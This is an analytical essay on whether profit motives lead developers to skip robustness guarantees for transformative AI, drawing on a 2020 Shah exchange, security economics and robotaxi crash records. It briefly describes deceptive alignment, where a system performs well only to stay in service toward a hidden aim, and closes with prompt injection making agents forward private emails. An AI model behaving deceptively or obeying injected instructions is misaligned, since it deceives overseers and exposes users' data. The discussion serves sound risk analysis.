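# Would commercial pressure alone lead developers to build transformative AI without robustness guarantees?

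## The claim and the 2020 exchange that stated it

Most developers of advanced artificial intelligence are companies that hope to profit from it. People who study the risks of AI disagree about how this affects safety. One view is that a company cannot earn much from a system that fails in unforeseen ways, so the wish for revenue will push developers to make their systems dependable before deploying them. The opposing view is that this holds only where failures are expensive for the company. A firm that has made sure no failure costs it much could go on building more capable systems, and profiting from them, without good evidence about how they would behave in new circumstances. If one of those systems became powerful enough to do catastrophic harm, the firm would have had no earlier financial reason to stop.

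Rohin Shah argued about this with one of his readers in 2020, in a handful of short comments that rely on several technical terms. Shah is a research scientist at Google DeepMind and the creator of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research on making AI systems do what people intend.

### Terms

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving, coined the term "transformative AI". In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) used it to mean AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since this left a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed test that AI could pass in any of three ways. The first is that AI systems can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. The second is that they can do, at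 roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or earned over half of its wages. The third is that a technology centred on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, drives the transition.

People tend to underestimate how large a change "transformative AI" refers to. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, blamed this partly on talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a far more modest change. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the shift after the industrial revolution was much larger than any produced by the Black Death or the two world wars. The threshold for transformative AI remains vague, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objected that it is far from obvious what a change on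 that scale would consist of.

Karnofsky meant the term to include systems that lack many human abilities and excel in only a few fields, so his definition does not rule out a system that started as a trading program. The definition is less clear about whether a system has to be used to qualify. His rough version concerns what AI does to the world, but parts of his detailed version concern what AI could do, so a system that never left the laboratory might meet only the detailed one. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast set off the 2020 exchange, defined the term by effect. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she described software with as much impact on the world as one of those two revolutions. Shah also argued in terms of effect. In that sense, a system becomes transformative only when somebody uses it or when it acts on the world without permission.

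*Reliability* is the rate at which a system does its task correctly in normal use. *Robustness* is acceptable behaviour in conditions unlike those of training, including deliberate attack. A program that answers an airline's refund requests and pays out the money could be reliable but have very little robustness. It might settle 995 of every 1,000 ordinary requests as the airline's rules require, but start refunding people who flew the week before when a volcanic eruption grounds every flight on a continent, or pay the same refund ten times to a customer who hides an instruction in a message. A program that misreads one ordinary form in twenty, but passes anything strange to a clerk, would be more robust and less reliable.

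*Alignment* means that the system's aims match what its developers or users intend. A program that aims at exactly what the airline wants but cannot read handwriting is aligned but unreliable. If a stranger can trick it into paying him, it is also not robust. A program could also look reliable and robust to the airline without being aligned, which is harder to spot. It might settle every request correctly, even in a crisis, because that keeps it in service and staying in service helps it towards some other end.

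A *robustness guarantee* is proof, or evidence strong enough to stand in for proof, that a system will not fail badly within stated conditions. The refund program may withstand every trick anyone tries on it, but the airline has no guarantee until somebody can show this. Years of good service do not provide one, because they cover only the conditions that happened to arise. A guarantee is also limited to what it states. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates specification and validation, which settle what a system is for, from verification, which checks whether it works as specified. A proof that the program never pays out more than the ticket price is a real guarantee, but the program could still pay the wrong person or have aims its developers never intended.

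Some recent research draws these lines differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats robustness as one of four parts of reliability, alongside consistency, predictability and safety, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses the same division. This broader definition makes sense because engineers in safety-critical fields set targets for the probability of a catastrophic failure. Most failures of AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves, are harmless but a few are disastrous, so an average success rate hides the risk of disaster. But the 2020 dispute needs the narrower usage, in which reliability excludes robustness. A firm earns money from reliability every day but sees the value of robustness only on bad days, so how much it will pay for robustness depends on what those days cost.

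A cheaper option than improving the program is for the airline to set its payment system to require a manager's signature for any refunds beyond €20,000 a day. The program is no more robust, but its mistaken payments now cost the airline at most €20,000 a day. This caps part of the *private loss*, the share of the damage from a failure that the developer or deployer bears. It does not limit the *external loss*, the share that falls on other people, such as passengers whose refunds never arrive. The reader who answered Shah based their argument on caps like this.

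### The exchange

The exchange arose from a draft report that Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, posted in September 2020. The report estimated when some developer would be able and willing to pay for enough computation to train a transformative model, using the human brain as the main basis for estimating how much computation that would take. The forecasting model's median was 2052, and Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gave her bottom line from the exercise as about 2050. She had warned in the announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the numbers were very much in flux.

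Shah summarised the draft in issue 121 of his newsletter and liked it enough to adopt its results with a few changes. Three concerned inputs to the calculation, such as how much anyone would spend on a single training run. The fourth concerned obstacles that a count of computing power leaves out. He wrote that a developer would have to make sure its model was aligned, robust and reliable, at least if it wanted to deploy the model and get economic value from it. He expected this to become easier after 2020, partly because there would be more research and partly because models would be more capable. He also thought a public backlash might delay deployment. If he had disagreed with Cotra only about such obstacles, he would have moved the median from 2052 to 2055 or 2060.

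So the remark that started the argument was about dates, and a modest one: three to eight years for all the obstacles together. Shah did not claim that the market would make transformative AI safe. His remark does contain an assumption that such a claim would need, namely that a developer who skipped the work on robustness would have nothing worth deploying. (The dates themselves have aged badly. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post that looked back at the report in 2026, judged its premises impressively correct and its conclusion twenty years too late. Nothing in the argument about robustness turns on them.)

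The reader disputed the assumption, replying that being "inner aligned (or deceptively inner aligned)" is enough for a model to have economic value, at least in a business that meets two conditions. First, the business needs a usable training signal, a measurable quantity that tracks economic value and that developers can train a system to increase. The reader's examples were the time users spend on a social media platform, the net income of an algorithmic trading company, and even the share price of any public company. Second, the economic damage from non-robust behaviour has to be limited. An algorithmic trading company, which lets software decide what to buy and sell, does not need a robust or reliable model if its system limits how much each trade can lose.

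Ofer, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, quotes a definition of "inner aligned" that sorts failures by their cause. A failure is outer misalignment if the feedback during training was itself bad, and inner misalignment if the feedback was good but the system still generalised wrongly to new situations. Read strictly, this makes inner alignment quite demanding, since a system that generalises well is already some way towards being robust. But the reader also accepted *deceptive* alignment, in which a system does well on the training signal only because doing well serves some other aim. That makes the requirement much weaker, because the trading company then needs only a system that makes money for as long as it is trading, whatever its real aim.

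Shah conceded the point for ordinary software. Logistic regression, a simple statistical technique for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, has earned people money, and it hardly makes sense to ask whether it is aligned. But he denied that the point applied to his own claim, which was about transformative systems. Their downside risk, he wrote, is "almost certainly not limited".

The reader then combined the two cases by suggesting that transformative AI might arrive through the efforts of a trading company. Such a company can limit what the reader called its mundane risks, for instance by letting the AI control only a fraction of its fund. But the true downside would include the end of humanity, which no limit on the fund would prevent, and the reader asked why we should expect the systems to start losing money before then. Shah had used "downside risk" to mean everything that could go wrong,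 while the reader was pointing out that a company decides what to spend based on the part that would affect its own finances.

Shah did not address the question about losses. He predicted that the route would not lead to transformative AI, because he could not see how a trading system would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. He granted that one could imagine a nearly omniscient trading system that reshapes the world because it is a superintelligence, while its makers think it is not one and so believe that their losses are bounded. But he thought it unlikely that such a superintelligence would appear, and also unlikely that the researchers would be so wrong about what they had built.

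In their last reply, the reader narrowed the claim, saying that if a trading company led in AI, investing more in its "safety-indifferent" research might never look unprofitable in expectation before either a catastrophe or a lasting escape from the danger of one. Such research raises capability and includes spending on safety only where that raises the developer's own profit. The reader added that the claim could be true whatever the researchers observed, believed or did.

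That last addition answers Shah's point about researchers being badly wrong. Suppose another year of research has a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe and otherwise earns the company $1 billion, and that the owners have $10 billion to lose. The expected gain is $990 million and the expected private loss is $100 million. The research looks profitable even to owners who know the exact odds, because their calculation leaves out the external loss, which is nearly everything the catastrophe would destroy. (The owners would presumably also want to avoid dying, but that is a different motive from profit.) The reply to Shah's other point is weaker. Shah had doubted that trading work leads to transformative AI, and the reader answered by describing a world in which a trading company already has the lead, which assumes what Shah disputed. By the end, the reader was claiming that a certain course of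 events was possible and Shah was claiming that it was improbable, and both could be right.

### Five premises

Neither of them set the reader's argument out in steps. Spelled out, and widened from trading to any business of the same kind, it needs these:

1. Developers make their systems as robust as deployment requires, and no more.
2. In some businesses the deployer can cap the private loss, so deployment there requires little robustness.
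3. Work in such businesses can lead to transformative AI.
4. No warning failure makes safety-indifferent research unprofitable first. A warning failure is one that falls short of catastrophe but is visible and costly enough to change what the developer does.
5. No other force, such as the law, insurers, public opinion or the scruples of the developer's own staff, reverses the result.

If all five hold, a developer can arrive at transformative AI without ever having had a commercial reason to obtain a robustness guarantee.

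Both sides can accept premise 1. Shah's original remark comes close to stating it, since he linked work on robustness to the desire to deploy and make money. They disagree about how much deployment requires. "Deployment" here covers more than a public launch. In a separate discussion with Ofer, Shah took it to mean running a system mainly to get useful outputs, rather than to study how to improve it. He guessed offhand that if AI causes an existential catastrophe, there is about a 95% chance that it will come only after deployment. By that definition, a trading company deploys its program on the first day it trades real money. No customer has to trust the program, and perhaps nobody outside the company ever looks at it. In that case, deployment requires only what the company itself decides is acceptable.

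Premise 1 also has a gap that neither of them mentioned. Shah spoke of models being robust, but a customer may well insist on a robust product without insisting on anything close to proof. Customers could then demand all the robustness Shah expected them to, and developers could still build transformative AI without guarantees.

The reader's case on premise 2 is plausible as a matter of design, but a limit works only if it operates when the software misbehaves. The brokerage Knight Capital learned this in 2012, when a faulty trading program nearly destroyed it. Shah disagreed most clearly with premise 3. The reader's condition about a training signal also belongs under premise 3, because a company with a measurable reward that tracks value can directly turn more research into more capability, while a company without one may get stuck at systems too limited to be transformative.

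Nobody in the exchange seems to reply directly to premise 4, except that Shah doubts researchers could misjudge their own system so badly.

Neither of them argued premise 4 through, although Shah's wider optimism about AI rests partly on developers noticing failures and fixing them as they go. Much depends on this premise. Both could be right about what deployment requires, but at different stages, because the reader describes a trading program of modest ability and Shah describes the transformative system it might turn into. The question is then whether the company would see any sign, in terms it cares about, that it had passed from one stage to the other.

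The argument needs all five premises to be true, so it is more fragile than it sounds. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give all five together about a 33% chance. But refuting a premise would defeat only this argument. Developers might still build transformative AI without guarantees for reasons unrelated to capped losses, for example because a rival was about to build it first.

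### Three readings of "alone"

The claim that commercial pressure *alone* would produce this outcome can mean three things, and they call for different evidence.

The claim can mean that commercial pressure is sufficient without other motives, such as a government wanting the system for its army or a scientist wanting glory. Evidence for this reading would be a profitable business that kept improving its systems for ordinary business reasons.

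It can also mean that commercial pressure is the only force present. This is a thought experiment about what firms would do if they cared only about profit and faced no regulators, courts or insurers. Premise 5 is then true by assumption. An economic model can answer the question under its own assumptions, but the answer may not hold in a world with courts and regulators.

It can also mean that commercial pressure outweighs the other forces, so regulators and uneasy employees push back but fail. Premise 5 is then a factual claim about how strong these forces are, and it could be true in one country or decade and false in another.

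The reader's final reply fits the thought experiment best. It concerns what looks profitable and expressly sets aside what the researchers do, so a company could find the next round of research profitable but call it off without contradicting the reply. A prediction about what developers will actually build needs the third reading, and the reader offered no evidence for that reading in 2020.

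## How much robustness a profit-seeking firm will pay for

A firm can usually buy a little more safety for a little more money, so it has to decide how much to buy. Premise 1, that developers make their systems as robust as deployment requires and no more, makes it sound as if there were a single required level. Economists have a simple way to work out how much safety a firm that cares only about profit would buy.

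### The firm's problem

Write s for what the firm spends on safety, p(s) for the chance that its system still fails badly after that spending, and L for the firm's private loss from such a failure. The firm chooses s to make this sum as small as possible:

p(s)L + s

The firm's expected loss is p(s)L. The firm keeps spending as long as another dollar reduces that loss by more than a dollar. A developer doing what the reader in 2020 called "safety-indifferent" research would follow this rule.

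Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb applied the same reasoning to computer security in 2002. In *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), which explains their model for managers, the loss L covers the cost of finding and repairing a breach, the revenue a firm loses when its reputation suffers, and successful lawsuits. So if customers would abandon a product after one bad failure, L is large and the firm will spend heavily on safety even if nobody requires it to.

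Take an invented example, with money in millions of dollars:

p(s) = 0.10/(1 + s)

A firm that spends nothing on robustness runs a 10% risk of a bad failure. Spending $1 million halves that risk, but reducing it to 1% takes $9 million. Each additional dollar reduces the expected loss by 0.10L/(1 + s)² dollars. The firm stops spending when this reduction falls to one dollar, which happens when (1 + s)² = 0.10L.

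If a failure would cost the firm $1 billion, the firm spends $9 million on robustness and accepts a 1% risk. If the firm caps its loss at $40 million, it spends only $1 million and accepts a 5% risk. If a failure would cost everyone, including the firm, a total of $100 billion, society would want the firm to spend $99 million, which would reduce the risk to 0.1%.

| Whose loss counts | Loss from a failure | Safety spending | Risk of failure | Expected loss plus spending |
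|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with a cap | 40 | 1 | 5% | 3 |
| Firm without a cap | 1,000 | 9 | 1% | 19 |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 99 | 0.1% | 199 |

The cap protects the firm but not other people, who would bear $99,000 million of the damage from a failure with or without it. Failure is now five times as likely, so their expected loss rises from $990 million to $4,950 million, while the firm comes out $16 million ahead.

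The last column also shows how much a system must earn before these costs to be worth deploying. The cap lowers that threshold from $19 million to $3 million. It therefore makes the firm's existing products less robust and also leads the firm to release products it would otherwise have shelved.

The calculation never yields a guarantee, because with this p(s) the risk shrinks but never reaches zero. Gordon and Loeb assume the same about security breaches. The firm would need about $100,000 trillion at stake, many hundreds of times the world's yearly output, before it would push the risk down to one in a million. A profit-seeking firm might still buy a guarantee if somebody sold one cheaply, but a cap reduces what it will pay. If an outside laboratory offered a perfect proof that the system could not fail badly, the firm without a cap would pay up to $19 million for it, because that is what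 the risk and its own precautions cost it now. With the cap, it would pay up to $3 million.

A firm's safety budget can be a misleading measure of how seriously it takes safety. With no precautions, the capped firm would expect to lose $4 million, and it spends $1 million, or 25% of that, on safety. The uncapped firm would expect to lose $100 million and spends $9 million, or 9%, so the capped firm looks more careful when spending is measured as a share of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb showed that, for two broad classes of p(s), a firm should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it would otherwise expect. Mathematicians later extended the rule to many other functions, though researchers have also found exceptions.

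Even the absolute amount a firm spends can be a misleading guide to how secure its systems are. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an imaginary appliance maker with several databases to protect. The firm spends less on a $100 million database with an 80% chance of a breach than on an equally valuable one with a 20% chance, because the example assumes that the worst weaknesses are the cheapest to fix. By the paper's formulas, the first database still ends up safer, with about a 1% chance of a breach compared with 4% for the second.

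### One AI provider and its clients

Many businesses that use AI rent a model from another company, so two firms with different interests each decide how much to spend on making it safe. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) worked out how much each would spend if it cared only about profit.

Tsoy's example is a group of competing travel agencies that all use one provider's language model to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. In the main version of the model, only the clients (here the agencies) bear such costs. The provider pays nothing for accidents, on the grounds that it does not fully control how clients train and deploy its model. Events then run in four steps:

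1. The provider decides how much safety training to do, measured by the amount of data it uses, n.
2. Each client bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each client decides how much safety data of its own to add, k.
4. The clients compete for customers by choosing how much to sell.

Everyone in the model anticipates later steps, so Tsoy solves it backwards from the last one. The provider bargains with each client over how to split the gains from their deal, and both treat every other deal as settled. The provider's share depends on its bargaining power.

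Accidents become rarer as safety data accumulates, following a power law like the ones researchers use to describe how language models improve with more data. A client's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost that would remain after perfect training, b is the size of the accident costs that more data can reduce, and β sets how fast data reduces them. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 and discounts the provider's data, since general data suits a travel agency less well than records of its own customers. (Tsoy counts n so that a model with no extra safety training has n = 1.)

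Each client then adds this much data:

k = max(0, T − n^ρ), where T = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

A unit of data costs λ, so the client spends λk. The variable A measures how much the client's profit falls when its costs rise. The client checks how much useful safety training the model already has and tops it up to the target, T. If β, λ and n are all 1 and bA equals 0.10L, the formula becomes √(0.10L) − 1, which is the rule from the invented example. The rules match because Tsoy's accident costs have the same mathematical form as one of Gordon and Loeb's functions. A cap therefore has the same effect here. A client that limits its accident costs has a smaller b, a lower target and a less safe chatbot.

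Tsoy finds that competing clients generally spend more on safety than would maximise the profit of the whole industry, including the provider. A client with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from its rivals, but the industry gains nothing when customers switch between clients. For example, with five clients whose products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β set to 1, the formulas give each client a target about 53% above the level that is best for the industry.

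More competition does not necessarily mean more safety. In the same example, going from two clients to five lowers each client's target by about 17%, because each one sells less and so gains less from preventing accidents. Industry profit is also a low standard. Tsoy's measure of market welfare adds the benefit to consumers, and by that measure the five clients spend too little. They would spend too much only if their products were closer substitutes. Even this measure leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, which Tsoy considers only in an appendix.

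The provider has a weaker reason to invest. It profits from safety only through its fees, which it negotiates after it has already paid for the training, and each client pays only part of what the training is worth to it. The clients as a group would pay the provider to do more, but they bargain separately, and none will pay for a benefit that its rivals share. Suppose clients pay by subscription, the provider gets half the gain from each deal, and ρ is 0.5. As long as the clients still add their own data, the provider then collects only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry.

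This shortfall does not necessarily make the product less safe, because as long as clients are topping up training to a target, they make up for whatever the provider leaves out. The industry does waste money, since each client pays separately for training that the provider could have done once. Safety suffers only if the best amount of training by the provider would have exceeded the clients' target. If the provider does so much training that clients add none, competition among clients can raise its fees enough that it invests more than is best for industry profit. Tsoy therefore says only that the provider *may* underinvest.

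In one of the paper's variations, the law moves part of the clients' existing liability to the provider. Neither safety nor profits change, because the provider recovers the money through higher fees. In another, clients switch to a free model that anyone can download, and total investment in safety is generally lower because no provider is investing on behalf of all of them. A third variation adds competing providers, which lowers fees but does not change safety levels, though it does not include a race to develop a more capable model first.

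Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors that a power law can describe. A travel agency can count its chatbot's bad answers and measure how much they decrease with more data. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to draw a similar curve, and the agencies would bear very little of the damage from a catastrophe. Tsoy also assumes that AI does not disrupt the market. In the model, AI lowers costs only slightly, so no client can use it to drive out the others, and skipping the extra safety data carries only a small penalty. Transformative AI would break this assumption almost by definition. The model therefore gives some support to Shah's view that the wish for revenue leads firms to pay for safety, but only for products like the travel agencies' chatbot.

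Even for such products, the results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model one provider with a single client and find that weak safety rules can reduce safety. Tsoy, who models several competing clients and uses a different cost curve, finds no such effect.

### Why insecure software sold

Tsoy's clients know how much safety training the provider has done before they agree on a fee. Software buyers have rarely been so well informed. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives explain insecure systems at least as well as missing technology does. The paper helped found the economics of security.

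His clearest evidence about private loss comes from fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless, and stayed careless until they were hit by epidemics of fraud. American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security. A bank that bears its own losses also has a reason to spend its security budget well. The invented example above leaves this out, because in it a firm can become safer only by spending more.

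Anderson gave a different explanation for why software companies sold products they knew were insecure. A program becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, the first copy costs a lot to produce and later copies almost nothing, and customers find it expensive to switch. Such markets tend to end up with one dominant firm, so it is worth more to enter early than to finish the product first. Anderson described the resulting attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and called it perfectly rational. Strict security could even make a product less attractive, because it made work harder for the outside developers whose programs drew customers to the platform.

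Customers who cannot judge security make this worse. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will at first pay the average, $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars come to market, and the price drops to $1,000. A company that makes its software more secure is in the same position as the owner of a good car, because it pays for the improvement but cannot charge customers for it.

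One remedy is to have an expert test and certify the product, which is about as close as the software market came to selling guarantees. Under the Orange Book, an early American scheme, the government tested products that it planned to use itself. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme that came later, the vendor chose and paid the tester. Anderson complained that vendors shopped around for the most lenient tester, and that none of the half-dozen or so disputed evaluations he had worked on was satisfactory. If customers for AI demand evidence of robustness, developers will have the same reason to look for a lenient tester.

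Anderson also showed why testing gives so little assurance against deliberate attack. He imagined a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year should find about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but that is only 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that the defender has missed the attacker's bug. (The paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which appears to be a slip; correcting it strengthens his point.) The defender can improve the odds by removing a whole class of bugs at once, or by making the critical part of the system small enough to check completely. But Anderson thought vendors were unlikely to make the critical part that small soon, because doing so would put off outside developers.

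In *Security Economics*, Anderson traced how the study of these incentives grew from a first workshop in June 2002 into a discipline with a significant influence on policy. The US Council of Economic Advisers accepted in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that private firms may rationally invest too little in security because part of the damage falls on others.

The problem of buyers who cannot judge quality has been harder to fix. Anderson and Tyler Moore were still describing it in a paper that the blog TaoSecurity quoted in *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007). In *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a more recent model on the Bank of Canada's website, firms invest too little in security because clients cannot see what they spend. Firms can try to signal their spending, but they still underinvest unless a regulator sets a minimum or makes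 them bear their clients' losses.

Weak commercial incentives for robustness may be less of a problem for AI than they were for boxed software. A large company can test a model for months before signing a contract to rent it, which a family buying a computer in 2001 could not do. A provider that runs the model on its own machines can also correct a fault for every customer at once. That limits the damage from ordinary faults, but it also makes it more tempting to release a model early and fix it later.

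### What premise 1 leaves open

Premise 1 is right about the motive, but "as robust as deployment requires" should be "as robust as is profitable". A firm may make a product much more robust than a launch requires if failures would cost it enough. It may also provide less robustness than customers would pay for if they cannot tell whether they are getting it.

A reader could accept the formula and still disagree with Shah about how large L is. Nor can we tell from the formula whether a trading company's limits on its losses would hold. A firm without such limits still cannot lose more than it owns, which may be far less than the harm it causes. The formula also has no term for the risk that a rival might build transformative AI first.

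It also assumes that p(s) is known. A travel agency can estimate it by counting bad answers, but a developer has to guess when its system is more capable than any built before. Research could improve that guess, and a firm with a lot to lose might pay for it. The capped firm in the invented example would not pay much, because even perfect knowledge could save it at most the $3 million it already expects to spend or lose.

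## What deployment has required of self-driving cars and software agents

If developers make their systems only as robust as is profitable, we would expect them to take far more care when failures are expensive for them. Comparing robotaxis (self-driving taxis) with software agents is a useful way to check this, since companies sell both to the public without a robustness guarantee.

### Uber and Cruise

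On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time it discarded its earlier estimate of where she was heading. Uber had not designed the software to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk. The employee behind the wheel, who was supposed to intervene, was looking at her phone. Uber's test cars had passed two million miles in total a few months earlier, whereas American drivers average about one death every 85 million miles.

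Uber stopped testing immediately after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test about a week later. The company resumed testing on a small scale in Pittsburgh that December. In December 2020 it handed its self-driving division to a rival, Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora. The division was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year by then, so the crash was probably only part of the reason Uber gave it up.

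On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented what its cars could do safely. Cruise later paid federal authorities $2 million in penalties for its incomplete reports of the crash.

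That sum is small compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had put into Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the taxi service. The company attributed the decision to the cost of expanding and to growing competition. Losing the permits probably cost Cruise far more than the fines did, because it kept Cruise off the road while a competitor expanded.

### Waymo

The competitor was Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. By Waymo's count, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They had 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers covering the same areas. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the rates were 0.01 for Waymo and an estimated 0.21 for human drivers.

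Waymo chose the comparison, but it publishes the method and the crash reports so that others can check them. The figure for human drivers excludes freeways and is adjusted for injury crashes not reported to the police. Experts quoted by the Los Angeles Times in *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) cautioned that the data reflect limited operating conditions. Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, but its fleet was growing quickly, and the newspaper's later analysis found that the rate per mile is falling.

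There is much less evidence on deaths. Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to provide fairly good evidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers, who then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with that death rate would have about a 5% chance of driving that far without killing anyone. Waymo's cars have only just driven that far, and they have been in fatal crashes, though Waymo did not appear to be at fault in the three that the Los Angeles Times described.

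Waymo's recent problems have been with robustness. It opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 but paused them in May 2026 because its cars had driven into construction zones. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo had also recalled about 3,000 vehicles for passing stopped school buses and suspended service in Georgia and Texas after cars entered flooded streets. After freeway rides resumed in July, three taxis entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic.

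On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, but it paused freeway rides in all its US markets (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*) and later filed two more recalls. Waymo had acted first in May, but the repair it considered good enough in July did not satisfy the DMV in November.

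### Tesla

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in each car ready to step in. Those cars had nine crashes in about 500,000 miles between July and November, according to Jacobs's *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*. Tesla began removing the employees in January 2026 and expanded the driverless service to Dallas and Houston in April and to three Florida cities in July. In September it added the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. Federal regulators opened an investigation a day after its first public rides, ABC News reported in *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026). By late November Tesla had about 1,300 robotaxis registered in Texas, according to IBTimes Australia's *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab*.

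The safety record of this fleet is hard to judge. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of Tesla, counts 24 crashes in nearly two million driverless miles up to September. That is about 12 per million miles, but this rate is not comparable with Waymo's 0.67 because it includes every reported crash, however minor. Across all 43 of Tesla's robotaxi crash reports, with and without an employee on board, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*.

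The sources also disagree about injuries. Tesla claims none in 3.11 million driverless miles up to mid-October, while Motorhead counts a driverless crash that sent somebody to hospital. If there was one injury crash in two million miles, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.01 and 2.8 per million miles. Tesla's cars could then be far safer than Waymo's or only slightly safer than Austin's human drivers, whose rate Waymo puts at 3.25 per million.

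Tesla has made up for some missing robustness by restricting where and when its cars drive. They keep mostly to slower streets inside mapped areas. In October they still stopped at 11 p.m. in Austin, which Musk said was because the company was working on not running over pets in the dark. Tesla also has staff who can drive a stuck car remotely. Motorhead found five crashes that happened while these staff were driving, and in at least four of them the car had stopped or could not proceed by itself.

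Tesla's head of self-driving, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors in October that the main obstacles to expansion were still technical but might become mainly regulatory in the first half of 2027, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026). That fits Shah's description of a company that would earn more if it could make its product more robust.

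### Who enforced the standard

Regulators took the most visible steps, suspending Cruise and Uber. They also took Waymo off California's freeways without waiting for anyone to get hurt. But their requirements differ, so the same software can be robust enough to deploy in one state and not in another. Tesla carries passengers in driverless cars in Texas and Florida but not in California, where it still needs a person in the car.

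The companies' own losses also mattered. A robotaxi operator usually owns the car and supplies the driver, so it has nobody else to blame when the car hits someone. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within days. Still, compensation for one crash is small compared with what these companies spend on research, and much of what they could lose was permission to operate. This makes it hard to say what they would do if commercial pressure were the only force. Waymo's pause in May suggests they would still take some care, though Waymo knew that regulators were watching.

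Customers seem to have enforced the least. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave a record 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, three months after the construction-zone recall. Riding may be quite reasonable given Waymo's injury rate, but riders could hardly tell from their own experience. Somebody who travels 1,000 miles a year by robotaxi would expect an injury crash about once in 1,500 years at Waymo's rate and once in 265 years at the human rate. Riders are in much the same position as Anderson's used-car buyers. Published crash data help, but they exist largely because a federal order makes the companies report crashes.

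### Agents that strangers can redirect

An agent that browses the web, writes code or answers email has to read text that strangers wrote. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in that text, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. This is possible because a language model receives the user's request and the stranger's text in the same form, with no dependable way to tell which parts it should obey. An attacker might, for example, make the agent forward private emails.

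Developers have been open about the problem. When OpenAI released an agent in ChatGPT in July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it experimental and advised against high-stakes uses. In October the company released Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, and its head of security, Dane Stuckey, described prompt injection as an unsolved problem. OpenAI wrote that December that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, would probably never be fully solved, but it continued to offer the browser.

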